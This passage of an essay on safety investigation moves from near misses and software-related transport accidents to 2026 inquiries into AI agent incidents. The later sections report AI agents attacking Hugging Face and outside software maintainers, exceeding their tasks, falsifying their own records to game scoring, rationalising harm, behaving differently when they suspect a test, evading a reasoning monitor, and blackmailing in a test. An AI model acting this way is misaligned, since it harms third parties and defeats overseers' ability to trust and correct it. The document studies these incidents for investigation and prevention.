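If the triangle's ratios stayed constant, serious injuries would fall as fast as minor ones. But from 1999 to 2003, American workers' compensation claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent, while claims over $50,000 became only 7% less frequent, according to insurers' figures that the safety engineer Fred Manuele often cited.

The second claim proved badly wrong at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, operators starting up a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was its lowest ever, about a third of the industry average. That rate left out three deaths at the site that year and did not measure the risk of an explosion. An independent panel led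 by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe.

Injury rates mostly measure slips, cuts and strained backs. Better gloves and handrails reduce those injuries but have no effect on the level of liquid in a tower. A campaign to reduce injuries can do harm if it takes time and money away from maintaining equipment, or if bonuses for low rates make people stop reporting injuries.

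Before the explosion, Texas City had near misses involving the same vent system. The system had eight serious incidents from 1994 to 2004, and in six of them it released a cloud of flammable vapour at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. These incidents barely affected the injury rate, but someone who kept a separate accident triangle for releases from that system would have seen the danger.

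Heinrich was writing about accidents of the same kind, and his idea is reasonable within a single hazard. The Reagan data were useful because a helicopter that passes 150 feet below an airliner has gone through part of the same sequence as one that hits it. Before using small events to predict a large one, a safety analyst should therefore be able to name the barriers that remained and say how each could have failed. She shouldn't expect ankle injuries to predict explosions, for example, unless she can describe how a twisted ankle could have led to one.

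### Do organisations learn from them?

A near miss can prevent an accident only if someone acts on it. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They tested whether an airline's later accident rate depended on how varied the causes of its earlier events had been.

Airlines whose earlier events had varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose events had similar causes. The researchers' explanation is that an airline can dismiss a series of pilot errors by blaming the pilots, whereas a mix of pilot errors, maintenance faults and misunderstandings with controllers makes managers look more closely at how the airline works. The benefit was mostly limited to specialist airlines, which have a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines seemed to learn more from other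 companies' experience and from better technology.

This study was observational, so something else may explain the result. An airline that investigates thoroughly will probably find more kinds of causes, and may also be safer for other reasons. The variety of causes would then be as much a sign of good investigation as a reason for the airline's safety.

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley followed 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between airlines, such as size or quality of management. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident of their own, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

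Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents may be chance, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. Chance is a poorer explanation for the improvement after other airlines' accidents. The result for the less obvious near misses fits what happened at Reagan, where pilots and controllers dealt with close encounters so often that the encounters seemed normal.

Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses can make people bolder. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped some checks before launching a spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because it happened to be at a lucky angle to the sun. In the third, the angle was unlucky and the craft was lost. The manager made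 the same decisions in every version, but people rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through a dust storm or stop to protect the rover. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same official estimate of the danger.

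Their reaction was partly reasonable. If a manual gives a 40% chance that a storm will break the wheels, and three storms do no damage, the manual may be wrong. But even if the true risk is 40%, three storms would do no damage 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so a careful driver would lower her estimate only a little. The spacecraft case is a clearer mistake, because the near miss revealed a design flaw and people should have thought less of the manager than they did after a trouble-free flight.

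In a 2012 follow-up study, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how a near miss is described. People who learned that a house had come through earlier hurricanes undamaged were less inclined to protect it against the next one. The effect disappeared or reversed when the description included a detail showing how close the damage had come, such as a tree that fell just beside the house. When a helicopter passes 150 feet below an airliner, a report can accurately describe the event as "separation maintained visually" or as "150 feet from a collision, at night, with no alarm", but someone who reads the second description is more likely to ask about moving the route.

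## What investigators found when software was in control

The loose wire on the Dali had marks at its tip that engineers could find in a laboratory. Software leaves no such marks, so investigators depend on what the machine recorded. They may also find that nothing broke, because the software did what its designers specified. Investigation bodies have dealt with such cases for decades, first in aeroplanes and trains and more recently in cars.

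### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing people against the ceiling. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, and that at least 60 had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

An A330 has three identical units that measure speed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down before that happens. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. The computers had a filter for false angles, which worked roughly like this:

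1. Compare the three angles, and normally use the average of two of them.
2. If either of those two is too far from the middle value of the three, keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasts longer than a second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, return to the current readings when the 1.2 seconds are over.

The filter could handle a single spike or a lasting fault. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the fourth step let it through. The computers then reacted to a stall that wasn't happening.

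Airbus had reviewed and simulated the design in the early 1990s without noticing this gap. It caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours, so test flights were very unlikely to reveal it. An engineer could have found it on paper by asking what happens when the 1.2 seconds run out, though that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, was sent out as an angle of attack. It considered possible triggers including software faults, electrical interference and cosmic radiation, but never established the cause. Airbus could repair the barrier, the flight computers' software, without knowing where the false data came from. It was already changing that software in November 2009, while the source was still unknown, according to the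 aviation research firm CAPA (2009).

### The Cambrian line

On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, a computer sends speed limits to a display in the driver's cab, with no signs beside the track. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30, according to the RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The limit was meant to give people time to cross. A train that takes 20 seconds to reach a crossing at 30 km/h takes 7.5 seconds at 80.

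The signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and failed to load the temporary speed limits. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* explains that the signallers' screen wrongly showed them as loaded. The system's designer, Ansaldo STS, had intended signallers to check the upload on that screen, so their check could not have caught the fault.

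The RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) recounts that a train driver mentioned to the signaller that his display was not taking account of the temporary speed limits. Some of these limits had been in force for a long time, according to Modern Railways, so he probably knew them from memory. A driver new to the line would have had no reason to question the display.

If a trackside sign falls over, drivers lose one speed limit. Here one fault removed all the temporary limits from every train, and nobody got a warning. Engineers can reduce this danger by making the computer send a message even when there are no restrictions, so that the equipment on the train can treat a missing message as a fault.

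The RAIB also looked at how Network Rail had bought the system. It recommended that the company define its role as a client, including choosing competent suppliers, telling each one what safety evidence it expected, and keeping that evidence traceable throughout a project. The rail regulator closed two of the report's recommendations only in March 2024, more than six years after the incident, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024).

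### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aeroplanes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both accidents involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added to push the nose down in certain conditions because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aeroplane handled.

MCAS used only one of the aeroplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down as designed. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS could start again.

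Boeing had assessed this danger before the MAX entered service. In a simulator, it moved the tail surface as MCAS would and checked that pilots could cope, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On a real flight, the sensor's false reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off warnings that the speed and altitude displays disagree. The pilots in the accidents therefore faced several problems at once instead of the single one Boeing had tested, with no sign that the problems shared a cause.

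The NTSB, which was helping with both foreign investigations, examined this gap in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, though it had some evidence against this. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

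A specialist who examined only the sensor, the software or the alarms could reasonably have called that part acceptable. The danger came from how the parts combined, which is what STAMP analysts look for. This was also a common-cause failure, because one bad sensor reading both led the software to push the nose down and caused the confusion that made it hard to respond.

The evening before the Indonesian crash, another crew had a near miss with the same problem in the same aeroplane. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped them work out that they should switch off the motor that moves the tail surface. In their written report, the crew described the speed and altitude warnings but didn't mention switching off the motor, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

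The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to consider how all the alarms from one failure would together affect a crew, and the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle gets too high. The MAX returned to service in late 2020.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Car manufacturers have often relied on a person to catch what the software misses. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel was supposed to brake if the software failed.

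The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her path across the road. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response by one second because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

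These decisions made the operator the last safeguard, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing such cars on public roads.

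Uber's operator was a trained, paid employee whose only task was to monitor the automated driving. Owners of ordinary cars with automated steering have the same task, but they are not trained or paid to do it.

### Ford's hands-free driving

In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, and killed three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road without touching the wheel. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) says the driver of such a car becomes an "automation monitor".

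The Ford has a camera that checks where the driver is looking. It warns the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road, but a brief glance ahead restarts the count. In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the count but was too short for him to notice a stopped car.

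In Philadelphia, the system registered the driver as looking towards the windscreen. She was speeding through a work zone, impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. Investigators had a man in an identical car look at a phone held on top of the steering wheel. The system consistently classified this as looking at the windscreen.

The emergency braking had done well in official tests, but the American tests of automatic braking with a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph, about a third of the speed of these cars. The NTSB was therefore not surprised that the brakes had failed to react. Ford could truthfully say that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as KVIA reports, but that doesn't mean the design was safe. Ford let drivers turn off emergency braking and set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

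The NTSB's probable cause finding for each crash begins with the driver's failure to respond. The agency addressed its six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford, and none to drivers. It wants Ford to detect repeated short distractions, distinguish between a driver looking at a phone and one looking at the road, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It also wants federal guidelines for all manufacturers.

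A new federal standard will address part of the problem from September 2029. It will require most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The chance of a serious or fatal injury is below 1% at 39 mph, compared with about 76% at 74 mph.

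Distracted people also crash without driver assistance, and automatic braking does reduce crashes. But a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which the NTSB cites, found no further reduction in crash rates when cars also had partial automation. If automated steering makes driving more convenient but no safer, that benefit hardly justifies the risk that drivers stop paying attention.

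### Crashes the manufacturer didn't know about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an online forum. It learned of the other crash about a month later, when the NTSB called. The cars could send data to Ford, but not whether an airbag had gone off.

The BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car recorded nothing of the crash, and investigators never found out why. The one in the Philadelphia car saved only the last two seconds. Ford had to get a special tool from its supplier to read the driver-monitoring system's data. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

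These gaps also affect national statistics. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which such a system was in use, but they can report only the crashes they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. That leaves about 415 that Tesla learned of in other ways, still far more than Ford's total. Tesla drivers may use the system more, or Tesla's system may be less safe. Nobody can tell which from these figures, because manufacturers don't have to report how far people drive with the system on.

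The NTSB asked for standard data recording in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash. NHTSA planned to propose rules but dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new models to store the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, so manufacturers can evidently record this data. In 2026 the NTSB closed its old recommendations, judging the response to them unacceptable, and issued new ones.

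### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but they sometimes send questions to a remote human assistant. On the morning of 12 January 2026, one of them stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

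In this case the software had been cautious, and the human check made things worse. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. It would help to know what the assistant could see, how long they had to decide, and whether the car checked the answer against its own camera images.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. It said a software update had reached all its cars by mid-November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

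Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging but weak evidence, since schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded violations, which gave investigators evidence that didn't come from the company. Ford's investigators mostly lacked such evidence.

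The NTSB has added an incident from 25 March to the Austin case, according to Talk1370 (2026). It is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car braked but hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school. The child had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Koopman expected the final report on Austin to take the NTSB's usual one to two years. Waymo's software changes much faster than that. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California barred the company's cars from freeways in November 2026, and that within days Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over people directing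 traffic by hand. By the time the NTSB explains the Austin incidents, the software involved may no longer be in use, though the findings about remote assistants could still apply.

### Finding people who understand the software

No investigation body employs specialists in every control system. For the Qantas accident, the ATSB worked with its counterparts in France, where Airbus is based, and in the United States (ATSB, 2008). The NTSB now employs a vehicle automation investigator, whom *Fatal Crashes Involving Ford's Hands-Free BlueCruise Partial Automation System* (2026) lists among the presenters for the board meeting, but the agency still needed Ford to retrieve the data.

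In-house specialists are most useful for deciding what to test. The phone experiment required someone who suspected that the camera could not distinguish a phone from the road, but it required no knowledge of Ford's code. Investigators can test a system from outside in this way if recreating the situation causes the failure every time, and researchers have tried something similar with language-model agents. This would not have worked for the Qantas unit, because investigators knew of only three occurrences of its fault in 128 million hours of operation.

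## How AI agent incidents were investigated in 2026

If the transcript of an AI agent's failure survives and the model is still available, researchers can sometimes reproduce the failure easily with a replay, which means restarting the model from a recorded point and letting it continue, as often as needed. Two inquiries in 2026 differed in whether investigators could do this. In one, outsiders read about 1,300 transcripts at an AI company but could not run the model that had produced most of them. In the other, a government institute could replay the models freely, but it was investigating its own test.

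### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside study of the agents' behaviour, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR began work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them. The visit was planned for two days. The investigators pointed out problems with the data in each of their first two drafts, and each time OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in.

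The company and the investigators had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them not meant for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

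OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer was useful. Each agent's task in the test was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, found one another, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers.

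The investigation excluded more subjects than it covered. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also had to exclude the company's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

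The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded most of the subjects on which a safety investigator would normally make recommendations. For example, one researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers. A transport investigator would have promptly asked for the training records, but here the matter was out of scope.

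### Evidence that the agents had altered

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way covers the attackers well but is likely to miss agents that heard about the attack and did not join it. For the last visit, the company added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simpler search for agents that had used the main communication channel. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The investigators also had roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files that the agents had sent one another.

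METR checked for missing transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in its collection for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts lacked some small part, so the investigators could read a little over 90% of the activity. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, which an airliner's data recorder would have supplied, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

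More time on site corrected at least one misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, they might have published the mistake.

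At least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%, contained places where an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, a problem air accident investigators don't face with aircraft data. All the cases found were small, obvious trials. Where the agents gave an explanation, the stated aim was to deceive the automated scoring system, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful forgeries, which are hard to find.

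About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done and written, but they could not change one instruction and see whether the attack still happened.

### Using one of the suspects as an analyst

Three people can't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered the other 5% of the agents in the incident. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

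The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often left out the most important findings. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have made the agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. The investigators never caught the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have, since other copies of the model had just cooperated in something those copies knew was forbidden.

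METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and comparing the summaries would be a sensible precaution, but OpenAI might well refuse to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

### Who controlled the report

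OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. According to METR's published statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

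Arnold and Llerena objected in *The Guardian* that all of this happened with OpenAI's consent. The company could have refused the visit, and it had a say in the questions and the dates. The investigators answered in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outside investigators. This had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stood by their conclusions, and they praised OpenAI for calling in outsiders early and answering their questions. Nine OpenAI researchers had spoken to them in some depth.

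The footnote is admirably frank, but it also supports the critics. NTSB investigators, by contrast, don't need to be invited to investigate the next crash. Still, no law compelled access in August 2026, so the alternative was probably no outside report at all. The report is also unflattering. It describes hundreds of agents that recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. The defence is convincing for what the investigators published, but it doesn't address worries about what they weren't allowed to examine.

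The terms of such inquiries are not fixed. In September Anthropic described an agreement under which METR would investigate four of Anthropic's incidents for eight weeks, or longer if both sides agreed. METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

### The British institute's replays

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. It used to give them open internet access and switch off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cybersecurity test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Most attention went to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which did this in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment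 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In its written reasoning the model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if he or she were a character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with replays:

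1. They went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that, so they had a summary made at this point.
2. They replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real.
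4. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection made up the replies from the outside world.
5. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

This experiment applied the counterfactual test from accident analysis. With about four additions, Mythos 5's output usually described the attack as out of scope and harmful, but the model still attacked. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

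The other 22 runs are better evidence about the cause than the three that got the attention, although a model that ignores a plain prohibition is alarming. The model was able to stop, and usually did when told to. Facts about the victim did not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about who the victim was. The evidence is limited because, with so few runs, the true rate of ignoring the prohibition could be anything from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition was also in the model's summary, whereas such rules normally come from the user or the developer.

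The researchers also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and collected 15 kinds of bad argument from the answers of the models they tested. The most common, with a frequency of 90%, was that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, although Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. All 15 kinds supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Anthropic models did, so Järviniemi and colleagues did not attribute them to a lack of ability. They call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training records, so this remains a hypothesis.

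### Was it only one model?

To find out how common the behaviour was, the institute tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
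| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither of the last two models caused an incident, but a count of incidents would not show that their reasons differed. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might have caused incidents if the target had been easier or the model a little more skilled.

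Some of the other figures need care too. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. A simulator was inventing them, and nobody knows what the model would have done with real ones. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested, so their behaviour is not good evidence of what they would do if they suspected nothing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

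Anthropic published its own assessment of the July event on the same day, 23 October, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because of awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training. The institute's caution seems right, because its data can't separate the two explanations.

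Both organisations had something at stake. Anthropic sells the newer models, and the institute had designed the test and left the internet connected. The institute's October report deals only with the model's part in what happened, and the institute covered its own security failings in other publications. This division is understandable, but someone who reads only the October report will think of a dishonest model and not of an open network connection. The two organisations let a few of each other's researchers study the unredacted transcripts, and the institute is passing them to METR for an independent review. As in a transport investigation, parties with opposed interests shared evidence, but here there is no board to decide between them.

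### Mistake or disregard?

Replays like these are part of what researchers have begun to call **model forensics**, the attempt to work out why a model did something its user or developer didn't want. Usually the most important thing to establish is whether the model misunderstood what people wanted or understood and went ahead anyway, because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions help with a misunderstanding, but they do little if the model understood, and the developer then has to change the training or make the action impossible.

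The basic technique is to change one detail and run the model again. In a test scenario where a model had the opportunity to blackmail someone, it did so in 86% of runs. After researchers removed a single instruction from its prompt, it did so in 18%. Most of the behaviour depended on one sentence that a human had written, so the first figure alone could have overstated the model's own tendency to blackmail. The 18% rate is still high and needs a separate explanation.

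A model can also disregard a request for ordinary reasons. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seems to have avoided some fixes because they were tedious. An investigator could test this explanation by making the proper fix shorter without changing the rest of the task. If the model then makes the proper fix, it had understood the request all along. If it still takes the shortcut, it may never have understood what the user wanted.

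In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The company first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it took this back and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

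Replaying incidents with edited evidence revealed differences between cases that looked alike. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the rate of attacks dropped significantly, so the original attack looks like a careless mistake. In a different incident from the British one, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm as the evidence that the internet was real grew clearer, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

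An unreleased research model had seemed the best behaved of the three because it stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic replayed that situation too, the model kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

### Why behaviour does not settle the motive

Even a good set of replays leaves several explanations open, because an edit can have effects the researcher didn't intend. The sentence "this person is real" gives the model information, but it may also lead the model to treat the situation as a possible test, and models tend to behave better when they do that. If the attacks stop, either effect could be the reason. Researchers can add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to check whether any edit has the same result, but an irrelevant sentence doesn't suggest a test in the same way.

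Asking the model is no more reliable. Six of the seven models in the institute's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three of the seven. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit to Anthropic that harm was possible when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity too, and found signs that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded, but these signs were weak and the technique is new, so they shouldn't count for much.

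A further philosophical difficulty is that "it knew and didn't care" is a description made for people, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one settled view that it either acts on or ignores. It may answer a direct question one way and behave quite differently in the thirtieth hour of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar, that alignment training may carry over well to answering questions but poorly to long, difficult work.

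As in the Qantas case, a remedy doesn't have to wait for a full explanation. If an explicit prohibition stops 22 attacks in 25 and a closed network stops them all, a test laboratory can act on those results immediately. But someone has to notice the attack first, and the model's reasons for acting affect whether that happens. Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed it because, like the model, it treated the model's repeated claims about a simulation as true.

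### Incidents that nobody noticed

Like Ford, AI companies have sometimes learned late of serious incidents, even though they keep far more records. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts for runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The search missed a group of transcripts, and Anthropic learned of the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while staff were collecting material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

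Here too, an AI model was checking the work of AI models. The second search found all four known cases, which is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic already knew to look for those. A better test would be to hide invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on milder events on real websites, including the unfinished visa applications. In most of them Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one, a small model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, and the police complained that they didn't hear about it for two months. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. These cases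 are more like the near misses collected by a reporting scheme than the accidents examined by an inquiry. They also resemble ordinary office work more than a hacking exercise does, so they may be better evidence of what customers will run into.

### Sorting the causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan borrow from systems safety to divide the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, contextual factors from the task and surroundings, and cognitive errors from the agent's handling of the information it had. The two July incidents could be sorted like this:

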